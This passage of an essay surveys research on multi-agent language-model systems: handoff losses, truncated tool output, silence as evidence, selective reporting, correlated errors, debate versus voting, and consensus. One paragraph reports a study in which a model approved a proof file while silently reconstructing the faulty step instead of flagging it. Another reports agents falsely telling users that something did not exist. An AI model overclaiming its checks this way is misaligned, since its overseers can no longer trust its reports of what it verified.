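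M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The total loss combines the losses from changing the agent, compressing once, and compressing repeatedly. Liu ran all four arrangements with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where that model's total loss was largest.

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
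| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Liu detected no loss from changing the agent, and Astra's new agents did slightly better than the one that had been present throughout. For Sol and Astra, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record instead, notes of the same length recovered 70 per cent of the loss for Sol and 82 per cent for Astra, but only 40 per cent for the weaker Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

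These percentages may be somewhat too high for Sol and Astra, because Liu picked the worlds with the largest losses. If a chain did badly in some of those worlds by bad luck, any second attempt would probably have done better. On all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or about 61 per cent.

All six models did worse in the ordinary chain than as a single agent with memory. After eight lives, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four, or between two and a half and three for two of the models. Sol's chain lost almost nothing in worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, and about one mark in worlds that the single agent took more than four lives to solve or never solved. A world that an agent can work out in one life is easy to hand over, because the agent only has to write the answer in its note.

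The chain was good at preserving conclusions but bad at reaching them, since each writer could add only what a single life revealed. When a note by Sol stated a fact correctly, the next one did too 89 per cent of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time. In the worlds that Liu graded for this comparison, Sol's late notes stated 24 per cent of the facts correctly when Sol wrote them from earlier notes and 47 per cent when it wrote them from the record.

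Changing the instructions hardly helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Sol's score rose to 3.83 when notes could run to 1,500 characters, probably because they then had room for observations that were still unexplained. Doubling the limit again brought no further gain.

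Liu therefore recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' contexts and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. This works for eight short lives, but the writer still has to read the record, and a record of several hundred lives might exceed its context or overload its attention.

The result also raises a problem for theories of group justification. Suppose the eight records together establish a rule, but the last agent's note contradicts it. If somebody kept the records, the pooled evidence still counts against the team's belief. If each record disappeared with its agent, full disclosure by the remaining agents would reveal nothing against the belief, so it could pass Lackey's test, even though deleting evidence shouldn't make a belief justified. A defender of the test could extend its duties from gathering evidence to keeping it.

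### What the next agent needs to see

A chain can also lose information it was given at the start. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to pipelines of three or four stages, all running the same model. In the strict version, only the first stage received the problem, and each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage also received the original problem. Both versions used the same stages, instructions and output limits, so the gap in accuracy measures the effect of withholding the problem from the later stages.

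The largest gap in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 per cent of one set of problems in the strict version and 55.5 per cent in the full one. It solved 79.5 per cent in a single call, so splitting up the work lowered its score even in the full version. The newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37.0 points. All 21 models in the study were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not apply to the strongest models.

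The full version also gave the stages more text to read, and the extra text alone might have helped. To check this, Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks but kept its layout. This did not raise accuracy for three models on the other set of problems, so the benefit came from the content of the problem.

Much of the loss in one pipeline came from telling the first stage to list the numerical quantities and what the problem asked for. Suppose Ann is twice as old as Ben and their ages add up to 24. A list that gives only 2, 24 and "find Ann's age" also fits a problem in which Ann is two years older than Ben. Ann is 16 in the first problem and 13 in the second, so the next stage can't determine the right answer from the list. When the researchers told the first stage to include every relationship between the quantities, Gemma 3's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. Letting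 the first stage write prose, without telling it to include relationships, reduced the loss to 11.5.

If only one later stage can see the original problem again, it should be a stage after the information is lost. In a pipeline where the loss came between the second and third stages, showing Gemma 3 the problem at every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy, and showing it only at the third stage recovered 23.5. Showing it only at the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The second stage already had a good restatement and was still instructed to leave things out. By the same reasoning, the outage team's writer needs the temperature log more than the hardware agent does, because the hardware agent has already read it.

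It is harder to predict which stage will lose the most. Bu and colleagues had a rule that predicted this from what each stage passes on and what the next one may do with it, but the rule failed a test whose predictions they had fixed in advance. A developer would instead have to restore the original material to one stage at a time and measure the effect.

### Assessments that make cases look alike

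Some stages judge the material instead of condensing it. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) studied a chain of three agents. A collector reports a political claim neutrally, an evaluator writes a critical assessment of the report, and a decider sees only the assessment and rates the claim's truth. Fernandez used 50 claims, divided equally among five ratings from "pants-fire" to "mostly-true". With GPT-4.1 mini, the chain rated 48 per cent of the claims half-true, 42 per cent barely-true and none mostly-true.

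To find where the differences disappeared, Fernandez converted each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. He then averaged the points for each true rating and measured the distance between the averages. The collector left this distance almost unchanged, and the evaluator reduced it by 10.3 per cent. The reduction was 28.2 per cent for film reviews and 9.1 per cent for medical triage. An evaluator that passed the report on unchanged caused no reduction.

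This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores in the other two studies. The distance also shrinks if the evaluator writes every assessment in the same style. It depends on the set-up too. The figure for political claims was 41.7 per cent in the first version of the paper because the prompts were in Italian and the data in English. A larger distance also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Fernandez told the evaluator to look for signs that a claim was credible, the distance grew by 45 per cent, but the decider's ratings shifted strongly towards "mostly-true" and "true".

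A handoff can also keep a fact but weaken the requirement that follows from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that requirements an earlier agent had correctly identified often turned into cautions, which the next agent mentioned and then ignored.

### When a handoff is still worth its cost

These losses don't mean that one agent should do everything, because an overfull context causes mistakes too. The model by Anchan and Sen also gives the number of steps an agent should take before handing over. If each agent takes m steps, the loss h from a handoff costs h/m per step, so it shrinks as m grows. But with k new tokens per step, and λ more unreliability per token, the cost of a longer context grows by about λkm/2 per step. For long tasks, the sum is smallest when

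m = √(2h / λk)

With the ledger values h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005 and k = 400, this gives about 4.5 transactions per agent. Handing over after every transaction would involve too many handoffs.

To estimate h on their real ledger task, Anchan and Sen let an agent process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a handoff note. Agents with a note of about 183 tokens failed on 2.0 per cent of the scored steps, compared with 5.2 per cent for those that continued the conversation, but they had much less to read. After adjusting for this, Anchan and Sen estimated a handoff loss of 0.036, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The estimate was lower with longer notes and higher with shorter ones.

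The ledger agents had a clear set of things to record (the balance, the open holds and the latest transactions), but it wasn't clear in Liu's chains which observations would matter. The formula also assumes that every handoff loses the same amount, whereas most of the loss in Liu's chains came from repetition. The formula is therefore more useful for bookkeeping than for an investigation like the outage, where it would probably underestimate the loss from handoffs.

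### Evidence cut before an agent reads it

A chain can lose evidence before its first agent reads anything. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined an agent that finds the causes of computer faults from kernel traces, which are detailed records of what an operating system did. The agent's tools returned lists of programs and events, and the surrounding software cut off anything beyond a fixed length before the model saw the result.

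In 720 runs, 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third, had text cut. Each cut also left the result in a format that ordinary software could no longer parse. Yet the largest prompt filled less than 6 per cent of the model's context window, so there was room for the missing text.

This filter kept whatever came first, rather than selecting rare or relevant facts. The tool always listed its fields in the same order, so a field's position decided whether it reached the model. Among results that were cut short, the early field showing programs that had started during the recording reached the model in 99.3 per cent of calls. The late field showing programs that were already running reached it in only 4.7 per cent. The agent also found the cause more often when the faulty program had started during the recording (40 to 55 of 60 runs) than when it had been running all along (0 to 24 of 60).

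This looks like strong evidence that the cut caused the wrong answers, but faults in programs that are already running might also be harder to find. Comparing the agent before and after the repair couldn't settle the question either, because Sehgal and colleagues added two new analysis tools when they repaired the cut. They therefore put the cut back into the repaired agent and changed nothing else. The table gives the results for faults in newly started programs.

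| Version | Correct answers | Median tool calls | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0.61 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 0.34 |
| With the cut and the fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 0.31 |

Accuracy didn't fall, but the agent made 28 per cent more tool calls with the cut and 43 per cent more when the fields were also in reverse order. The researchers had predicted that reversing the fields would hide the faulty program and lead to wrong answers. The reversal did remove the program from every list, but the agent found it at the top of other tables because the program produced 14 per cent of all events in the recording.

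The effect may be different when a fault shows up in only one place. In a recording from a production system, one of five similar programs was faulty and produced about 1.4 per cent of events. The cut removed all 128 records in the list that contained the faulty program. The repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs, and the agent with the cut in 0 of 5. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that they have shown what the cut destroys and how much extra work it causes, but not how much of the gap in accuracy it explains.

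The same system divided its investigations among workers, and each could choose whether to send its findings to the agent that wrote the verdict. In a set of runs with 554 workers, 51 per cent stopped exactly at their step limit, and 98 workers sent nothing. The agent writing the verdict could not tell whether a silent worker had found nothing, run out of steps or failed to report a finding, and it treated the silence as "nothing found".

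### When silence is evidence

Reading silence this way is sometimes right. If a major bridge in your city had collapsed this morning, you would probably have heard, so not having heard is a good reason to think it is standing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied such reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the five conditions that Goldberg considers sufficient for it to be reliable. The table applies them to the outage team's writer, which has received no report of a hot switch.

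| Condition | What it requires in the outage team |
|---|---|
| A source exists | Some agent has the job of reading temperatures |
| Its coverage is reliable | That agent would discover an overheated switch and report it |
| Enough time has passed | The report would have arrived before the verdict |
| There is silence | No such report has arrived |
| The hearer is receptive | The writer would have noticed the report |

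The outage team meets the first condition but not the second, because the hardware agent thinks a hot switch too ordinary to mention.

Coverage is the probability that a fact would have reached the agent if it were true. Let p be the probability of a fault before the agent considers the silence, and c the coverage. If nobody ever reports a fault that doesn't exist, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(fault | silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

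The table shows the results for p = 0.3.

| Coverage | Probability of a fault after silence |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 0.003 |
| 95% | 0.02 |
| 82% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 4.7% | 0.29 |

Silence nearly rules out a fault at 95 per cent coverage, but at 50 per cent a fault remains a serious possibility. The top and bottom rows use the delivery rates of the two fields in the kernel-trace study, assuming that everything after delivery worked perfectly. An agent that saw no sign of a fault in the late field should have remained almost as suspicious as before. The 82 per cent figure is the share of the 554 workers that passed something on. It would be an upper limit on coverage if workers with a finding were as likely as the rest to send nothing.

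False alarms weaken silence as evidence. If an agent reports a non-existent fault with probability f, the last term in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). An agent that raises the alarm half the time whether or not there is a fault has c = f = 0.5, so its silence leaves the probability of a fault at 0.3.

Coverage also falls along a chain. Suppose an agent notices an overheated switch with probability 0.95, reports what it notices with probability 0.95, and a coordinator forwards the report with probability 0.95. The writer's coverage is then 0.95³, or about 0.86, and if the writer hears nothing, the probability of a fault is still 0.06. That is almost three times what the writer would calculate if it considered only one of the three steps.

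### Silence that looks like a search

The first agent in the chain may itself misread a silence. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size. The service didn't recognise "vice_president" and returned no results for it, without giving an error. An agent that trusted the empty result would report that companies of that size have no vice-presidents.

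The researchers tested twelve models on services that accepted only certain terms but didn't publish all of them. The models noticed the problem in 12 per cent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 per cent, they told the user that something didn't exist when it did. The services were chosen for this flaw, so these rates don't apply to tools in general, and several of the researchers work for Monid, the company that provided access to the services. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the tool's machine-readable description, attempts with mistaken terms fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

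An agent may also read the evidence of a problem and still not report it. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the file. In the runs where it approved the file, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. One interpretation the researchers give is that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. A reader who knew only that the model had opened the file would have overestimated how much of it the model had checked.

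Agents seem to fail to pass on or use evidence much more often than they misunderstand it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 300 records of agents at work in which an agent ignored or didn't share a relevant result that was available, and only 14 in which an agent misread a result. The first count combines ignored results with unshared ones, so it doesn't show how often the other agents never received the result.

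An explicit negative report is better than silence, but only if it covers the right places. The writer can tell what the agent checked from "I read the temperatures of all twelve switches from 13:30 to 14:10, and none was above 80 °C", but not from "No hardware problems". The benchmark *GroundEval* (2026) applies this standard to questions such as whether somebody wrote a report on an incident. A correct "no" counts only if the agent also searched the places where the report would be.

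Even so, an agent often can't verify its own coverage. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, points out that Goldberg's principle is reliabilist, meaning that it depends on whether the news would have arrived, not on whether the hearer has checked. People may be unable to tell whether the news system they rely on is good or bad. Levy still thinks that they can rely on coverage for the broad outlines of important scientific claims, but not for small corrections or obscure topics. A writer might similarly assume that it would have heard about a complete network outage, but not about a link that was losing a small share of its traffic, which was the problem that mattered in this case.

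### A sender that reports only favourable truths

A sender can also withhold reports deliberately, choosing which true findings to pass on so that they favour one side. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how the tobacco industry did this.

In their model, scientists know that treatment A works half the time, but not whether treatment B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact slightly better, working, for instance, 55 per cent of the time. The scientists test B in small studies, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of B, learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only those real studies in which B happened to do badly.

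In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99 per cent sure that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Each policy maker reasoned correctly from the evidence it received. Part of the effect came from double counting, because a policy maker could receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this, the propagandist had less influence, but the results were otherwise similar.

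Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when the studies were larger. Large studies are less likely to point the wrong way by chance, so the propagandist has less to share. But adding scientists could make policy makers do worse if each still listened to the same number of them, because more studies gave the propagandist more misleading ones to choose from. An agent team has the same weakness if its agents produce many small findings and one agent decides which findings the writer sees.

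An invented example shows how much a reader's conclusion depends on knowing the sender's rule. Suppose scientists run twenty studies of treatment B, with ten patients each, and B works either 55 or 45 per cent of the time. The sender passes on every study with four or fewer successes. Five studies qualify, each with exactly four successes. A reader who starts with a 0.4 probability that the 55 per cent rate is correct, and treats the five studies as if they were unfiltered, divides the odds by (55/45)² for each study and ends with a probability of 0.08.

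Now suppose the reader knows that there were twenty studies and that the sender forwards every bad one. The other fifteen must then have had at least five successes each. The probability of such a result is 0.738 if B is better and 0.496 if B is worse, so fifteen of them multiply the odds that B is better by (0.738/0.496)¹⁵, or almost 400. The reader ends with a probability of 0.97 that B is better. The five messages are the same in both cases, but when the reader knows the number of studies and the sender's rule, the silence about the other fifteen outweighs them.

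If the software agent in the outage team looked only for evidence against the release, the writer could make a similar correction, but only if it knew how many records the software agent had examined and which ones that agent would have reported.

Selection can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one study for each treatment in every round. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment, because the journalist gave both sides equal space even when most studies favoured one.

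A developer could cause the same problem by asking each agent for one finding for and one against the leading explanation. Such a request can bring out evidence that nobody has mentioned, as the structured discussions on HiddenBench did. But if an agent has forty findings against the release and two in its favour, reporting one of each makes the evidence look balanced. The writer would be less likely to misread the evidence if the agent also reported both totals.

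## Whether agreement among agents adds justification

Suppose the developer replaces the outage team's single writer with five. Each reads the reports without consulting the others, and all five blame the release. Their agreement seems to support that conclusion much better than one writer's word would.

1. Each agent is right more often than chance.
2. The agents' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.
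3. The agents agree.
4. Therefore the answer is probably right, and more probably than if one agent had given it.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785 for votes between two options. If five independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

Now suppose that the agents answer independently only half the time. The other half, all five give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. This could happen when they all rely on the same line of the ticket. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the majority is now right only 76.8 per cent of the time, and unanimity loses most of its value as evidence.

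| | Always independent | Common draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five is right | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| Answer is right when all five agree | 98.6% | 74.2% |
| Answer is right when all ten agree | 99.98% | 70.8% |

In the last column, agreement among ten agents is weaker evidence than agreement among five, because ten independent agents rarely all agree. When ten do agree, they have probably repeated a common draw.

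Agreement adds more justification the more likely it is when the answer is right than when it is wrong. This ratio is about 69 to 1 for five independent agents, 2.9 to 1 with the common draw, and 2.3 to 1 for a single agent. A reader who already has all the team's evidence learns nothing more from a unanimous vote about the switch, though the vote may reassure the reader that it hasn't misread the records. Agreement is most useful to a reader who receives only filtered messages, but that reader is also badly placed to find out whether the agents relied on the same thing.

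The first premise can also fail, and voting then makes errors more likely. If each agent is right only 20 per cent of the time when hardware is at fault, a majority vote of five is right about 6 per cent of the time in those cases. In the hidden profiles of HiddenBench, the facts that every agent shared led even capable models to do worse than guessing.

### How often models make the same mistake

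Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using more accurate models may therefore make agents' errors less independent, even though each agent is more reliable.

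Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of votes. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, its best member 71.8 per cent, and nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 per cent, where independence would have made them right almost every time.

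"Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included items that divided the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when the models chose the better of two responses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions and found the same pattern. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

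*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports more favourable results. Four models from different families each solved a problem alone, and their most common answer was used to choose one of twelve solutions written by a single model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method chose a correct solution 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for a majority vote among the twelve solutions. On graduate science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

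The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Kohli compares a mixed panel with truly independent voters and with the panel's best member, whereas Liu compares a mixed panel with repeated samples from one model. Different models are more independent than repeated samples from one model, but much less independent than the voters in Condorcet's theorem.

The kind of question also matters. Liu calls the chance that all M models agree on one wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect such a case. In the simplest version,

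floor = sᴹ · E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a model which errs falls for the most tempting mistake. If four models all fail on 30 per cent of problems and s is 0.6, the floor is 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or about 4 per cent. The measured floor was zero on the competition problems and 14.3 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The panel's most common answer was right on only 45.8 per cent of that test, so at least 24 per cent of its unanimous answers were wrong.

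Multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers, so agents that are both wrong are more likely to agree. If two independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the answer they agree on is right 84 per cent of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers, it is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Two agents that independently arrive at the same eight-digit number therefore deserve more trust than two that both choose "release" from a list of three suspects.

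Mixing models also doesn't prevent errors that agents share because a filter withheld the same information from all of them. If a filter keeps the temperature of switch 7 from all five writers, they may all wrongly blame the release, even if they use models from five companies.

### Agreement by exchanging probabilities

Agents can also come to agree by talking. Aumann's agreement theorem, the starting point for Konigsberg's argument, covers the ideal case. Two agents begin with the same probabilities, observe different things and update by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for an event A are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

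To prove this, let M be the set of possibilities that the two agents' common knowledge leaves open, and let q₁ and q₂ be their probabilities for A. M divides into smaller sets, one for each body of information the first agent might have. The first agent's probability for A must be q₁ on each of these sets, since otherwise q₁ wouldn't be common knowledge. P(A | M) is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the second agent gives P(A | M) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

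John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if two such agents each have finitely many possible observations and take turns announcing their probabilities, updating each time, they agree after finitely many turns. As with the connectors, the agreed probability may not be the one their pooled evidence supports, even after an exchange that seems productive.

In this invented example, the network log shows one of three patterns and the hardware log shows one of three others. The nine combinations are equally likely, and each one identifies the cause of the outage.

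| | Hardware pattern A | Hardware pattern B | Hardware pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pattern 1 | Switch | Release | Switch |
| Network pattern 2 | Release | Switch | Switch |
| Network pattern 3 | Release | Release | Release |

The network agent has seen pattern 1 and the hardware agent pattern A, so the switch is to blame.

1. The network agent puts the switch at 67 per cent. Pattern 3 would have given zero, so the hardware agent can rule it out.
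2. The hardware agent began at 33 per cent. With pattern 3 gone, it moves to 50 and announces that. Pattern C would have given 100, so the network agent can rule it out.
3. The network agent moves from 67 to 50 per cent, and further announcements change nothing.

The agents have listened, revised and met in the middle, and either could have been certain after reading the other's log.

Perfect reasoners would rarely get stuck like this. If the nine combinations weren't exactly equally likely, patterns 1 and 2 would almost always lead to slightly different percentages, and the hardware agent could work out the pattern from the decimals. Language-model agents probably can't rely on this, because rounding to the nearest ten per cent hides such small differences, as does the variation that Smolin and Wilder found when a model reasoned about the same case twice.

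Some agents can't reach agreement no matter how long they talk, because they can't tell the relevant possibilities apart. In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak simulated an agent with outdated knowledge that had to treat three of four assessments of a technology as equally likely. The agent moved as far as it could toward a coordinator's target, but it ended up about 900 times as far from the target as from the nearest version of the target it could represent. A developer who sees this pattern should give the agent better tools instead of another round of discussion. The method requires someone to specify beforehand which possibilities each agent can distinguish.

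### Debate compared with a plain vote

Debates among agents usually end in a majority vote, so counting votes before the first exchange as well shows what the talking added.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using seven benchmarks and groups of five agents. Each agent read every other agent's answer in the decentralised version, and only some of the others' answers in the sparse version. In the centralised version, one agent combined all the answers.

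| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Qwen's average depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where a vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of decentralised debate scored 76. Without that benchmark, both methods average about 73 per cent over the remaining six, while Llama's vote still leads its best debate by two points. So, at least for short debates, the results better support the claim that debate adds nothing to a vote than the claim that it does harm.

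Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Their model agent keeps a count for each possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to its count. With seven counts for the right answer and three for a wrong one, it is right 70 per cent of the time. In each round it reads five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. If every answer is right with probability 0.7, it can expect to add 3.5 right counts and 1.5 wrong ones, giving 10.5 right counts out of 15, which is 0.7 again. An agent's accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected accuracy stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

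Discussion among agents can remove the benefit of a vote. Suppose five independent agents, each right 70 per cent of the time, talk until they are unanimous, and the discussion leaves their average accuracy unchanged. Their joint answer is then right 70 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote before the discussion, though often divided, would have been right 83.7 per cent of the time. The unanimous answer is no more reliable than a single agent's opinion.

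The model is built on the assumption that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. To give right answers an advantage, the researchers let agents keep any correct answer once they had given it, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9 per cent. This method requires an answer key, and when they used the previous round's majority instead, debate reached at most 76.3 per cent, still just below the plain vote.

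Exchanging real arguments could make a group more or less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two rounds of debate in ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Compared with a vote taken beforehand, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise. The largest change was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. On the same questions, the accuracy of a group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent.

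Wynn and colleagues found that agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising a reward for correct answers didn't reduce these changes.

These are small, old models, but a newer one also agrees too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of people discussing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash stood in for each participant, starting from that person's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for the agents in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode.

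Shao then replaced the puzzle's well-known letters and numbers with neutral words. In reasoning mode, 98.7 per cent of all groups still agreed, but 74.0 per cent agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12.0 per cent on the familiar version.

Another test, on the familiar puzzle, separates agreement caused by reading other agents' messages from agreement caused by reasoning alike. When agents couldn't see one another's messages, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it had come from reading the messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, so the agents would mostly have agreed anyway. Hiding messages can prevent only the first kind of agreement.

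In all three studies of debate, every agent received the whole question and no agent had private facts. The studies therefore don't show that agents should vote instead of talking when the evidence is divided among them, as in a hidden profile.

### Consensus in larger groups

With many agents, a consensus may reflect the group's size and the model's tendencies more than any evidence. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game with no correct answer. Agents play in pairs, each picking one of two words, and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. For large groups, the researchers simulated agents using word probabilities measured from four models.

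Above a certain size, groups that reached a consensus always settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The group's word wasn't always the one that individual agents preferred. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". This game had no correct answer, so if a developer ran a large team ten times and got the same word each time, the agreement would not confirm that the word was right.

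In many systems, agents hear only from their neighbours in a network. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 1,280 simulations in which agents read a summary of their neighbours' beliefs about 20 medical statements and then revised their own. Changing the network's structure or giving agents social roles altered individual revisions but hardly affected the overall consensus. Adding models fine-tuned as specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus. The result suggests that a developer gets more variety from different models than from telling one model to play different characters, though a larger shift doesn't necessarily make the consensus more accurate.

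Regular factual feedback doesn't always keep a group's beliefs accurate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception*, simulated 12 school classes using questionnaires and six real exams. After each exam, every agent learned its own result and then exchanged assessments of classmates with up to three others, for three rounds. The error in the class's collective ranking of its members, measured as one minus its rank correlation with the exam ranking, rose from 0.066 after the first exam to 0.124 after the sixth.

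An exam corrected only an agent's beliefs about itself. Its beliefs about classmates depended on messages, and every message made it more confident, regardless of what the message was based on. After an agent has received nineteen equally weighted assessments of a classmate, the twentieth gets only about a twentieth of the total weight, so the agent's estimate would barely change if the classmate had improved. This may explain part of the rise in error. The experiment doesn't settle the cause, because the final error stayed between 0.121 and 0.131 when the researchers removed the agents' restricted views, their trust ratings or their access to evidence about peers. The collective ranking was still fairly accurate at the end, with a correlation of 0.876.

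Networks can also converge on the truth. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 agents identify a film. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new private clue, such as "crime", updated its probabilities, and then revised them after reading those of its neighbours. In both networks, the agents' beliefs concentrated on the right film and closely followed a standard model of learning in networks, which guarantees success under four conditions.

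- Information can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent keeps using its own evidence.
- No single clue is decisive.
- For every wrong answer, some agent receives clues that can distinguish it from the right one.
- No agent starts by giving the truth a probability of zero.

The researchers set up both experiments to satisfy these conditions, and *Pulp Fiction* was the right answer in both. The guarantee also applies only while new private evidence keeps arriving. Once the outage team has read its logs, further rounds only pass the same evidence around.

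### How the order of messages can decide the outcome

Agents can average probabilities, but they often pass on plain statements, which may contradict each other. In *BeliefFlow*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues model this with agents that send their current beliefs one message at a time. The receiver revises its own beliefs to include the message, keeping as many of them as it can. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, they all end up with the same beliefs, whatever the order of the messages.

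*Characterizing Consensuses in Belief Flow Networks* (Schwind, Bourgne and Inoue, 2026) examines which beliefs a network of agents can come to share. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible, the only possible consensus combines all of them. If they conflict, the consensus can depend on which agents speak when. AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026) informally describes the condition a candidate consensus must meet. Some of the agents' initial beliefs must support or reject the candidate, and an agent that rejects it must disagree with a supporting group among the agents that can influence that agent. Given the network and the initial beliefs, checking a candidate is no harder than reasoning about how one agent revises its beliefs.

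An example from the earlier paper shows how much the order can matter. Alice believes there will be a lockdown tomorrow, and Bob believes transport will run normally. Charles believes there will be no lockdown, but that transport would stop if there were one. Bob accepts whatever he hears, while Alice and Charles need more than one message to abandon a firm belief.

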